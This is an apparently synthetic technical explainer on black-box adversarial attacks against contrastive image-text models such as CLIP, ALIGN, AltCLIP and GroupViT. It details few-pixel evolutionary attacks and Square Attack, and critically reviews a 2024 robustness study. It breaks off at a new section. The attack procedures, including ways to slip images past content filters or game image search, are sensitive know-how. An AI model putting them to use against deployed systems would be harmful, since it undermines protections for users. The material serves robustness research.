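# Black-box adversarial attacks on contrastive vision-language models: how they work and how robust CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT are

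## Contrastive image-text models and what a black-box attacker can see

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, for an image and a sentence that belong together. Because the embeddings share one space, a program can compare any image with any sentence. Engineers use this to sort images into categories, search photo collections by typed description and flag unwanted pictures. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

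An adversarial attack deliberately changes an input to make a model err, often by so little that a person looking at the image would ignore the change. An attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel value to increase the model's error the most. A black-box attack works without that model's weights or gradient. Its difficulty depends on how the model turns an image into an answer and how much of that answer the attacker can see.

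### Two encoders and one training objective

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, which they collected by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 query terms. Each training step uses a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns the $i$-th image into a vector, which a linear projection maps into the space shared by images and text. The result is rescaled to length 1 to give $u_i$. The text encoder and its own projection produce $v_j$ from the $j$-th text in the same way. Because both vectors have length 1, their dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

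A batch therefore gives $N^2$ cosines, of which only $N$ belong to true pairs. Training pushes those up and the other $N^2 - N$ down. The half of the loss that concerns images is

$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)}$$

This half of the loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ texts in the batch as possible answers, and it is small when the right text gets nearly all the probability. The other half does the same for each text, with the images as possible answers. CLIP averages the two halves, while ALIGN, Google's counterpart to CLIP, adds them (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*). The ALIGN paper also uses a temperature $\sigma$ in place of the $s$ in the formula above, where $s = 1/\sigma$.

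The scale $s$ is learned during training. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07) and capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

This loss only requires the matching text to have a higher cosine with the image than the other texts in the batch do, and adding the same amount to every cosine would leave the loss unchanged. True pairs therefore don't need a cosine near 1. They can be fairly far apart, and an attacker can exploit that gap. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) studied ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that add sound to images and text (ImageBind's image encoder started from CLIP's). It found that the embeddings of inputs with related meanings are only loosely grouped, and that a perturbed input can be much closer to an arbitrary target than any natural match is.

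### From cosines to a label

Zero-shot classification means labelling an image without any training on the classes in question. The user writes a prompt $t_k$ for each of $C$ classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose prompt has the embedding most similar to the image's. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the probability of class $k$ for image $x$ is

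$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp\big(s\cos(f(x),g(t_k))\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\big(s\cos(f(x),g(t_j))\big)}$$

The right-hand side is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Radford and colleagues note that this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder, and they compute those weights once and reuse them for every image. An attacker who alters only the image therefore changes one vector, $f(x)$, while the text vectors stay fixed. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, although accuracy varies with the wording of the prompts and the choice of labels.

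If a photo of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the prompt for "dog", 0.27 with "wolf" and 0.22 with "cat", and the scale is 100, the scores entering the softmax are 30, 27 and 22. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so we can divide each exponential by the largest, which gives 1, $e^{-3} \approx 0.0498$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$. These sum to about 1.050, so the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.03%.

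The 95% probability rests on a gap of 0.03 between two cosines. A perturbation that lowers the "dog" cosine by 0.016 and raises the "wolf" cosine by 0.016 shifts the gap by 0.032, which changes the label to "wolf". At the scale with which CLIP's training began, the same three cosines would give roughly 51%, 33% and 16%, although the top label and the gap would be the same. The probability alone is therefore a poor measure of how close an image is to changing label. Someone who knows the scale $s$ can compute the gap as $\ln(p_1/p_2)/s$. Only experiments on particular encoders can show how much the pixels must change to move a cosine by 0.016.

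### CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) attacked four contrastive models, including AltCLIP and GroupViT, in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) built AltCLIP, a bilingual variant of CLIP, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. GroupViT comes from a collaboration between UC San Diego and NVIDIA (Xu, De Mello and colleagues, 2022). The table has two rows for ALIGN because two different models have that name.

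| Model | Image encoder | Input size (pixels) | Image-text pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 224 × 224 | 400 million, private |
| ALIGN, Google | EfficientNet-L2 (convolutional) | 289 × 289 | 1.8 billion, private |
| ALIGN, Kakao Brain | EfficientNet-B7 (convolutional) | 289 × 289 | 700 million, public |
| AltCLIP | CLIP's ViT-L/14, 14-pixel patches | 224 × 224 | CLIP's 400 million, then 2 million for the text encoder |
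| GroupViT | Small vision transformer with grouping, 16-pixel patches | 224 × 224 | 26 million, public |

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes each as a unit, much as a language model processes words. For a 224×224-pixel image, ViT-B/32 uses 49 patches, GroupViT 196 and ViT-L/14 256. A convolutional network such as EfficientNet slides small filters across the image. This difference affects which pixels are worth changing in an attack.

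OpenAI published the code and weights for CLIP, a name that covers five convolutional networks, three vision transformers, and a version of the largest transformer trained further at 336-pixel resolution. That last version achieved the 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Results for ViT-B/32, the smallest transformer, may not hold for it.

The ALIGN weights that researchers can download come from Kakao Brain, a South Korean AI company, not from Google. According to the model card for Kakao Brain's *ALIGN (base model)*, Google released neither its code nor its data. Kakao Brain trained its own version on COYO-700M, a public collection of image-text pairs, and Kakao Brain (2022) describes the result as an "unofficial implementation". Its image encoder has 66 million parameters, against 307 million in Google's largest ALIGN, the model behind Google's headline figures, according to the project page for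 Kakao Brain's *COYO-ALIGN*. On ImageNet it scores 68.6, close to the 69.3 of a Google model of the same size but well below the 76.4 of the largest. The model card's claim that the reimplementation matches or beats Google's reported numbers is fair for the smaller Google model. The largest does better on every measure in the project page's comparison except finding the right caption for an image on the MS COCO dataset.

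Botocan and colleagues cite Google's paper for the ALIGN model they attacked but list it among "open-source models", so they almost certainly tested Kakao Brain's weights. If so, their findings apply to an EfficientNet-B7 trained on COYO, and it is unknown whether Google's original model has the same weaknesses.

To build AltCLIP, Chen and colleagues froze the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 and replaced only the text encoder. They first trained a multilingual language model, XLM-R, to reproduce CLIP's text embeddings using 36 million pairs of parallel sentences, then tuned it on 2 million image-text pairs with the contrastive loss. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.5% with English class names and rose from 1.9% to 59.6% with Chinese ones. An attacker who changes only pixels therefore faces the same image encoder as in CLIP ViT-L/14, with different text embeddings as targets. A test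 that finds AltCLIP more robust than CLIP ViT-B/32 is mostly comparing two sizes of OpenAI's image encoder.

GroupViT's designers mainly wanted to divide images into meaningful regions, rather than classify them, without using hand-drawn outlines in training. Inside the encoder, learned "group tokens" collect similar patches in two stages, until eight segments remain. The model averages these segments and passes the result through a small network to produce the image embedding. Xu and colleagues also added a second contrastive loss, which uses extra prompts made from up to three nouns in each caption. NVIDIA has published at least two sets of weights. Its *Model Card* shows how to load groupvit-gcc-yfcc, which is named after the paper's training sets, while groupvit-gcc-redcaps is tagged with a different dataset, RedCaps. A robustness figure for GroupViT is hard to reproduce without knowing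 which weights were tested.

### What the system gives away

A deployed model is a chain of three functions. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\text{API}(x) = \text{post}\big(\text{model}(\text{pre}(x))\big)$$

The first step, *pre*, resizes or crops the upload to the fixed size the encoder needs, which can weaken an attack. The last step, *post*, determines how much of the output the client sees. Juuti and colleagues worked on ordinary image classifiers, but the scheme applies equally well to contrastive models.

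An attacker sees the most when an embedding service returns the whole vector for each image. Amazon's Titan is a commercial example, which Zhang and colleagues attacked without any knowledge of its internals. An embedding reveals more than a list of class probabilities because the attacker can choose the labels, by embedding any sentence and computing its cosine similarity with the image. A service that returns scores for a fixed list of classes reveals somewhat less, and one that returns only the few highest scores reveals even less. Google Cloud Vision and Clarifai both returned only the highest scores when Juuti and colleagues wrote. An attack that reads such numbers after each query is called a score-based attack.

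With a labelling service that returns a single tag for a photo and no score, the attacker learns only whether the tag has changed. In the dog example, the attacker would see no progress from a perturbation that shrank the gap from 0.03 to 0.001. Attacks can therefore need far more queries. Juuti and colleagues cite figures from an earlier query-only attack that aimed for chosen wrong labels on a conventional classifier. The median was roughly 10,000 queries per image with all probabilities visible, 50,000 with only the top score, and 2.7 million with only the label.

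Some attackers cannot query the target model while they build an attack. For example, a seller may want a product photo to turn up under unrelated searches. The search engine will compute an embedding when it indexes the photo, but the seller cannot query the index thousands of times beforehand. He can instead download a public encoder and perturb the photo until that encoder matches it to those searches, hoping the search engine's encoder will do the same. This is a transfer attack, and the public model is called the surrogate. The attack's success depends on how much the two models have in common. AltCLIP is the extreme case, because its image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which anyone can download. A transfer attack on it is therefore barely a black-box attack.

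The last attacker has no model and writes no code. To get a picture past a content filter, he lays a misleading word across it, or puts a paper sign in front of the camera, and posts the result. Zhang and colleagues note that when a filter misclassifies an image, whatever the attack method, dangerous material gets through or harmless material looks dangerous.

Attackers can combine these positions. The attack on Titan was what Zhang and colleagues call a hybrid, which prepares a perturbation on open encoders and then refines it by querying the target. A study may also give its attacker access that a real service would not provide. Botocan and colleagues changed the preprocessed image, the fixed-size array that enters the encoder. They reasoned that companies often publish their preprocessing code along with an interface that accepts images of that size.

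### Goals, budgets and measures

Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the top label the system gives to image $x$, $y$ for the correct label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. An untargeted attack succeeds when the label is wrong in any way, and a targeted attack when it is one particular wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose in advance:

$$\text{untargeted: } \hat{y}(x+\delta) \neq y \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \hat{y}(x+\delta) = t, \quad t \neq y$$

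Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the targeted goal is harder. In a search system, the equivalent of a target is a query text, and the attack succeeds if the image ranks high for that query.

A perturbation budget limits the size of $\delta$. Three measures of size are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of changed pixels} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

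(Strictly, L0 counts changed values, and a colour pixel has three of them. Work on pixel attacks usually counts the pixel once.)

The three measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 150,528 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 0.05, the default limit in Juuti and colleagues' algorithm, gives an L-infinity size of only 0.05, but the L2 size is about 19.4 and all 50,176 pixels change. If only 16 pixels change, from black to white, L-infinity is at its maximum of 1, L2 is about 6.9, and L0 is 16. Sixteen pixels is the highest limit that Botocan and colleagues tried, and it covers 0.032% of a 224 × 224 input and 0.019% of ALIGN's larger one.

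The query budget is the number of times the attacker may call the target model for one image. Botocan and colleagues allowed 30,000 calls, enough to test 300 candidate perturbations in each of 100 rounds. A service that charges for each call, or blocks customers who send thousands of near-identical images, also limits the number of calls, probably to far fewer than 30,000.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal within its budgets. Robust accuracy (RA) is the share of *all* test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. For $m$ attacked images and $n$ test images,

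$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of successful attacks}}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i\}$$

where the bold 1 counts an image when the condition in braces holds. Many studies attack only images that the model labelled correctly to begin with. If those are a fair sample, the attack is untargeted and the attacker leaves the already misclassified images alone, then with $A$ for the accuracy before any attack,

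$$\text{RA} = A \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

The factor $A$ can matter a lot. On 10,000 ImageNet images, Botocan and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 69.9% for AltCLIP, 56.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32, 54.4% for ALIGN and 31.9% for GroupViT, then attacked 100 correctly labelled images per model. If an untargeted attack had a 50% success rate on both AltCLIP and GroupViT, the two would be equally robust by that measure, but AltCLIP would still label about 35% of all images correctly and GroupViT about 16%.

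Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A stronger attack within the same budgets would lower it, so any measured value is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best attack those budgets allow.

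## Changing a few pixels by evolutionary search

An attacker who sees class probabilities can work by trial and error, changing the image, reading the new scores and keeping whatever helped. But there are many possible changes to try, because a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) treats the inputs of modern networks as too large for evolutionary search alone, so it searches the latent space of an image generator and tests the resulting pictures on CLIP.

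Changing only a few pixels is another way to shrink the problem, because sixteen pixels, each with a position and a colour, take 80 numbers to describe. Botocan and colleagues used this approach against contrastive models in July 2024, extending an older attack on ordinary image classifiers. They describe their study as the first to test ALIGN, AltCLIP and GroupViT against such changes, whether the pixels are scattered ("sparse") or joined in one shape ("contiguous").

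### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel of an image, but allowed it to take any colour. They represented each candidate attack as a list of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

To find a good candidate they used differential evolution, an optimisation method that Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by adding part of the difference between two candidates to a third. It needs no gradient, only a number that measures how good each candidate is. Su and colleagues used a class probability for this: the target's, which should rise, or the correct class's, which should fall. They kept 400 candidates for up to 100 generations. Each new candidate competed only with its own parent, and the better of the two survived.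 (Their printed formula adds the two candidates where the method should subtract them, presumably a misprint.)

Their highest success rates come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Changing one pixel changed the label on 64% to 73% of images, depending on the network. Those images came from Kaggle's version of the test set, which includes blurred and rotated pictures and some with random bad pixels. The sample also included pictures that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, using only correctly classified images, the rates were 23% to 35%. On 150 ImageNet images at 227 × 227 pixels, the attack fooled AlexNet, an early convolutional network, 16% of the time.

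Su and colleagues also tried changing random pixels to random colours on the Kaggle images. This changed the label on 50%, 42% and 16% of images for the three networks, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for evolutionary search. They describe the random search as 100 tries per image but also give both methods the same 80,000 evaluations, so it is unclear whether the comparison was fair. With only 100 tries, the random search would have had a far smaller budget.

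### How the search works on larger groups of pixels

Botocan and colleagues allowed changes to 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered or joined. For scattered pixels, a candidate consists of five numbers per pixel, two for position and three for colour, which makes 20, 45 or 80 numbers. Joined pixels form a row, a column, one of two diagonals or a square "patch" of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4 pixels. A candidate then consists of the position of one starting pixel and a colour for each pixel in the shape, which makes 14, 29 or 50 numbers. The search can move and recolour a shape but can't break it up.

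The starting population has 300 candidates with random positions and colours. The search then scores each one by a margin between two class probabilities:

$$F_{\text{targeted}} = p_t - \max_{k \neq t} p_k \qquad\qquad F_{\text{untargeted}} = \max_{k \neq y} p_k - p_y$$

Here $t$ is the target label and $y$ is the original label. The margin is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, and the goal of the search is to maximize it.

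In each generation, the algorithm makes 300 new candidates. Each begins as a mutation of the best candidate so far, $b$, using two others, $r_1$ and $r_2$, picked at random:

$$c = b + 0.55\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

A crossover step then replaces some values in $c$ with values from an old candidate. It starts at a random position in the list and copies one value after another, with an 80% chance of continuing after each copy. The table shows one pixel's update, using invented numbers.

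| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, $b$ | 120 | 80 | 250 | 10 | 30 |
| Random candidate, $r_1$ | 60 | 100 | 200 | 90 | 40 |
| Random candidate, $r_2$ | 100 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| $0.55\,(r_1 - r_2)$ | −22 | 22 | 55 | 22 | −88 |
| Mutated candidate, $c$ | 98 | 102 | 305 | 32 | −58 |
| With colours limited to 0–255 | 98 | 102 | 255 | 32 | 0 |
| Old candidate | 30 | 150 | 20 | 220 | 90 |
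| New candidate after crossover | 98 | 102 | 255 | 220 | 0 |

In this example, crossover started at the green value, copied 220 from the old candidate and then stopped. The result is a yellow pixel at position (98, 102).

The algorithm now applies that pixel to the image and queries the model. For the dog photo from the previous section, the untargeted margin starts at 0.047 (for "wolf") minus 0.952 (for "dog"), or about −0.91. If the yellow pixel lowers the "dog" cosine by 0.01 and raises the "wolf" cosine by 0.01, the probabilities become about 73% for "dog" and 27% for "wolf", and the margin rises to −0.46. The label is still "dog", but the algorithm can detect progress from the higher margin.

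Finally, the algorithm pools the 300 old and 300 new candidates and keeps the best 300. After 100 generations it has used its 30,000 queries.

This version is greedier than the original, so it can improve quickly and then get stuck. Every new candidate starts from the current best one, and crossover restores only about four old values on average, even when the list has 80. Pooling also lets the descendants of one good candidate displace the rest. Su and colleagues compared each child with its parent instead, and credited this with keeping the population diverse. Botocan and colleagues chose their settings by trial and did not compare the two selection rules.

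The targeted margin barely changes when the target's probability first starts to rise. With 1,000 classes, the target may begin with a probability of one in a million. A candidate that multiplies this by ten adds less than 0.00001 to the margin. Another that moves five percentage points from the top label to some third class adds 0.05, so the search selects it, although it may be no closer to the target. Early on, the search therefore mostly lowers the probability of the correct label. A margin between log-probabilities would give more weight to progress towards the target.

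### Success rates on six models

Botocan and colleagues attacked each model on its 100 correctly labelled ImageNet images. They changed the images after preprocessing so that differences in resizing and cropping would not affect the comparison. The prompts for the contrastive models were "a photo of" followed by the class name. They also attacked two conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and VAN-base, which uses "dilated" convolutions that combine pixels with gaps between them. These two label about 81% and 80% of ImageNet images correctly.

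The table gives the success rate of the most effective shape with 16 pixels.

| Model | Most effective shape | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 4 × 4 square | 74% | 99% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Scattered | 68% | about 78% |
| GroupViT | Scattered | over 55% | over 65%, roughly |
| AltCLIP | 4 × 4 square | almost 50% | about 65% |
| ResNet-50 | Scattered | at most 45% | about 50% |
| VAN-base | Scattered | 25% | about 30% |

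The untargeted rates, except ALIGN's, are estimates. Each is the targeted rate plus the typical increase that Botocan and colleagues give for that model: 15 percentage points for AltCLIP, 10 for CLIP and GroupViT, and 5 for the two classifiers.

Attacks that changed only four pixels, under 0.01% of the input, had targeted success rates of 58% on ALIGN, 50% on CLIP, over 55% on GroupViT and 35% on AltCLIP. GroupViT was less robust than CLIP at four pixels, although Botocan and colleagues rank it as the more robust of the two overall. With 100 images per model, a gap of five points is five images, too few to tell which model is more robust.

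The success rates of targeted attacks also depend on which labels the attacker chooses. Su and colleagues found that changing one pixel could make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog much more easily than for a car. Botocan and colleagues do not explain how they picked their target labels.

### What the evolution added

Each attack had a random counterpart that sampled 30,000 candidates with the same shape and number of pixels, but did not use scores to choose new candidates. Against ALIGN, untargeted attacks with 4 × 4 squares succeeded 85% of the time with random search and 99% with evolutionary search.

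So most of the attack's success on ALIGN came without any evolution. An attacker could have skipped mutation and crossover and painted random squares until the label changed, which requires seeing only the label, not the probabilities. Evolution still added 14 of the 15 points that were left. It may also have needed fewer queries to reach the same result, but the success rates don't measure that.

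The attacker gets 30,000 tries and needs only one to work, so the 85% success rate does not mean that a random square usually fools ALIGN. If all images were equally easy, that rate would require just one square in about 16,000 to change the label. Some images are surely much easier than others, but this experiment gives no reason to expect a single accidental change, such as dust on a lens or a few dead pixels in a camera, to fool the model.

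Evolution made more difference in targeted attacks on ALIGN, where random attacks other than the square succeeded less than 40% of the time, while nine evolved scattered pixels succeeded 64% of the time. On GroupViT, however, 16 random scattered pixels hit the chosen target about 47% of the time, as often as the best evolved square.

Evolution added very little against the two conventional classifiers. Random attacks came within about five points of the evolved rows, columns and diagonals, and on VAN-base even the best evolved attack was less than two points ahead of those shapes. VAN-base may have few weaknesses, or the search may have been poor at finding them. Su and colleagues expected more generations, a larger population or a better optimiser to raise their success rates, and the same should hold here. The low rates in the table are therefore what this search achieved in 30,000 queries,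 and a better search might achieve higher ones.

### Do the architectures explain the differences?

Botocan and colleagues offer an architectural reason for each model's result, but they did not test these reasons with ablations, experiments that change one component and keep everything else the same. The models also differ in training data, size and input resolution, and with so few models, many explanations would fit the results.

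#### ALIGN and 3 × 3 convolutions

ALIGN's convolutional image encoder uses 3 × 3 filters. According to Botocan and colleagues, a square of the same size can corrupt every pixel such a filter covers at once, and later layers spread the error. As evidence, they cite the targeted success rate, which rose from 58% to 71% when the square grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3, but only to 74% at 4 × 4.

A curve like this would flatten anyway as the easy images run out. On ALIGN, the scattered-pixel attack also improved between four and nine pixels, from 57% to 64%, and Botocan and colleagues describe both attacks' slopes from nine to 16 pixels as similar. The filter size could at most explain why the square gained 13 points in the first step and scattered pixels only seven, a difference of six images.

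ResNet-50 is a bigger problem for the explanation. It is also convolutional, yet scattered pixels worked best on it, and it was more robust than all four contrastive models. According to the study's abstract, models with convolutional image encoders are more vulnerable than those with transformers. Among the contrastive models, only ALIGN supports this conclusion, and the two convolutional classifiers are evidence against it.

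Botocan and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could work out a hidden model's filter size from the shapes that succeed. This would be unreliable, because at 16 pixels the square was also the best attack, by a small margin, on AltCLIP, which has a transformer.

On ALIGN, searching over scattered pixels did worse than searching over squares. A perfect search would never do worse, because a square is one possible arrangement of scattered pixels. Evolution evidently failed to bring 16 independent pixels together, and adjacent pixels evidently do more harm to this model than scattered ones. It is unclear whether this comes from convolution, the training data or something else. Comparing CLIP's convolutional and transformer versions could help settle this, because OpenAI trained them on the same data. If squares beat scattered pixels only on the convolutional versions, the case for convolution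 would be much stronger.

#### Transformers and scattered pixels

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a token, a list of numbers that it compares with the other tokens. Botocan and colleagues argue that changing scattered pixels does more damage because it corrupts more tokens at once.

In CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 49 tokens, 16 pixels at random positions touch about 14 tokens on average, while a 4 × 4 square usually touches only one.

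But scattered pixels were also the best attack on ResNet-50 and VAN-base, which don't divide the image into such tokens. A simpler explanation for all of these models is that the search can place each scattered pixel wherever it does the most harm, but can choose only one position for a whole square.

Squares were also more effective than rows on all three transformers, although the token account predicts the opposite. A row of 16 pixels crosses more tokens on average than a 4 × 4 square does (about 1.5 against 1.2 in CLIP ViT-B/32), so it should do more damage. Botocan and colleagues explain the result by saying that a square alters more information within a single token. That may be true, but if an attack can succeed either by spreading the damage across tokens or by concentrating it in one, the account no longer predicts which shape should work better.

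#### GroupViT and grouping

Botocan and colleagues think that GroupViT learns to leave disturbed tokens out of the groups it forms, which would protect the final embedding.

They did not check where the disturbed tokens went inside the model. GroupViT's robustness is also not very clear, since four scattered pixels hit the chosen target more often on GroupViT than on CLIP. There is also a selection effect, because GroupViT labels only 32% of ImageNet images correctly. Its 100 test images therefore came from the third that is easiest for it, while CLIP's came from the 56% that CLIP gets right. If GroupViT has higher confidence on its easy images, they would be harder to attack with or without grouping. A proper test would be to train the same small transformer on the same 26 million pairs without the grouping stages, then attack both versions.

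#### AltCLIP and depth

The study's best-controlled comparison is between AltCLIP and CLIP ViT-B/32, because OpenAI trained both image encoders on the same data. Botocan and colleagues attribute AltCLIP's greater robustness to its encoder's depth and size. That encoder, ViT-L/14, has 24 layers and produces a 768-dimensional embedding, while ViT-B/32 has 12 layers and produces a 512-dimensional one.

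AltCLIP's ViT-L/14 also divides the image into more tokens than CLIP's ViT-B/32, 256 instead of 49. Sixteen random pixels touch about 28% of the tokens in ViT-B/32, but only 6% in ViT-L/14 and about 8% in GroupViT, which has 196 tokens. Ranked by this percentage, the three transformers are in the same order as their targeted success rates at 16 pixels: CLIP, GroupViT, AltCLIP. So the number of tokens alone could explain the ranking, without differences in depth or grouping.

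This explanation is no better tested than the others, and it doesn't fit the four-pixel results, where GroupViT was weaker than CLIP. Three models are too few to settle much. Testing OpenAI's ViT-B/16 could help separate the two factors, because it has 12 layers like ViT-B/32 but four times as many tokens. Attacking CLIP ViT-L/14 with its original text encoder would show whether AltCLIP's different text encoder matters.

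### A sparse attack that uses gradients

*XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer attack on the same image encoder that AltCLIP uses. The attack changes only pixels on two thin lines that cross in an X. The lines cover 1,532 pixels of a 384 × 384 image, about 1.04%, which is roughly 33 times the share that 16 pixels cover at 224 × 224. The attack also limits how much each pixel may change and penalises abrupt jumps along the lines to keep them hard to see.

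The attack computes gradients on a CLIP-style surrogate instead of searching by querying the target. Over 200 steps, it adjusts the pixels on the X to push the image's embedding away from texts that describe the image and towards texts that don't. In the main experiment, Hu and colleagues used 300 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested four contrastive models on classifying them into COCO's 80 object categories.

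| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.0% | 67.0 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.7% | 52.3 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.7% | 37.3 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.7% | 34.3 |

The encoder that made AltCLIP look comparatively robust thus loses more than half its accuracy when the attacker can use gradients and change about 1% of the pixels. This makes the lower success rates of evolutionary search against AltCLIP weak evidence that its encoder is robust. The two results don't contradict each other, because the budgets, images and labels are all different. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) similarly notes that an ordinary network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

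Training data probably affects robustness a good deal, and similarity to the surrogate may too. The smallest encoder in the table lost the most and the largest lost the least, which fits the idea that bigger encoders are more robust. But size can't explain the 15-point difference in losses between the two ViT-L/14 models, which have the same size and patch width. That difference is as large as the one between OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

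### Replication and better search methods

As of January 2026, Botocan and colleagues had not revised their preprint, no journal publication was listed, and no one seems to have replicated their experiment. They released their code, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with more images or add the missing comparisons between encoders.

They could also try a better search method. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists slow convergence and heavy computation as the main drawbacks of differential evolution. The alternatives it covers include CMA-ES, which Su and colleagues had already suggested. This evolutionary method adapts its own settings as it runs and converges faster, but its solutions are less varied. Another, OPPSLA, automatically writes small programs that select which pixels to try. The review reports that it runs three times as fast as earlier methods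 and uses few queries. A third, CriPI, looks for the most influential pixels first and reaches 83% success with five pixels in about a minute per image, but it needs partial access to the model, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

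## Searching with similarity scores

The pixel attacks in the previous section change a few pixels by any amount. An attacker who sees the same scores can instead change every pixel slightly, within an L-infinity budget, and this takes far fewer queries. Changing sixteen scattered pixels changed ResNet-50's label on about half of the images, with 30,000 queries per image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changed a ResNet-50's label on every ImageNet image the model had classified correctly. It needed 73 queries on average and changed no value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

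The method carries over to contrastive models with little change because it needs only one number after each query, a measure of how well the attack is going. Other researchers have used scores in a similar way to create images from scratch that a model matches to a chosen text, or to dozens of texts at once.

### How Square Attack works

Square Attack is a random search, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, it works like this:

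1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower the red, green and blue values by $\epsilon$, choosing at random for each colour.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether all the values in the square should lie $\epsilon$ above or $\epsilon$ below those of the original image.
3. Query the model with the new image and compute the loss.
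4. Keep the square if the loss has fallen. Otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, a value that was 0.40 in the original image is always 0.35 or 0.45 during the search. Successful perturbations usually lie at these extremes, so the search loses little by ignoring the values in between.

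In the standard setting, with a budget of 10,000 queries, the first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 input. The algorithm halves that area eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000, which leaves squares of 3 × 3 pixels. The large squares find rough improvements quickly, and the smaller ones then refine them.

Square Attack needs no gradient because it decides whether to keep each change by comparing the loss before and after. Many earlier black-box attacks estimated the gradient by making small changes and measuring how the scores responded, which takes many queries. Defences that work by hiding the gradient don't stop Square Attack.

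Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a slightly different version of the search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, if the loss is smooth and the pixel values are unconstrained. That point may not be the best attack available, and real attacks do constrain the pixel values, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

One experiment on ResNet-50 replaced the squares with other shapes. The attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles, and 339 with the same number of pixels scattered at random. The proposed explanation is that a convolutional filter fits entirely inside a square at more positions than inside any other shape of the same area. This argument doesn't carry over directly to a vision transformer, whose patches don't overlap.

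This result is compatible with the one in the previous section, where scattered pixels did better than squares on ResNet-50. The whole perturbation there was 16 pixels, so it mattered that the search could place each one separately. In Square Attack, each square is one step towards a perturbation that covers the entire image.

#### Aiming for a particular label

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The obvious targeted version is the highest other score minus the target's, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it wasted queries. They suspect that the highest-scoring rival keeps changing during the search, so that one step partly cancels another. They used this loss instead, where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $t$ is the target:

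$$L = -z_t + \log\sum_k \exp(z_k) = -\log p_t$$

In a contrastive model, $z_k$ is the scale $s$ times the cosine between the image and the prompt for class $k$.

The logarithm helps most at the start, where the evolutionary search in the previous section could hardly detect progress. Raising the target's probability from one in a million to ten in a million lowers this loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%.

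Even with this loss, making a model predict a chosen label is much harder than making it predict any wrong label. On Inception v3, another convolutional classifier, the targeted attack always succeeded but took 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 for the untargeted attack.

### Pulling an image towards a chosen text
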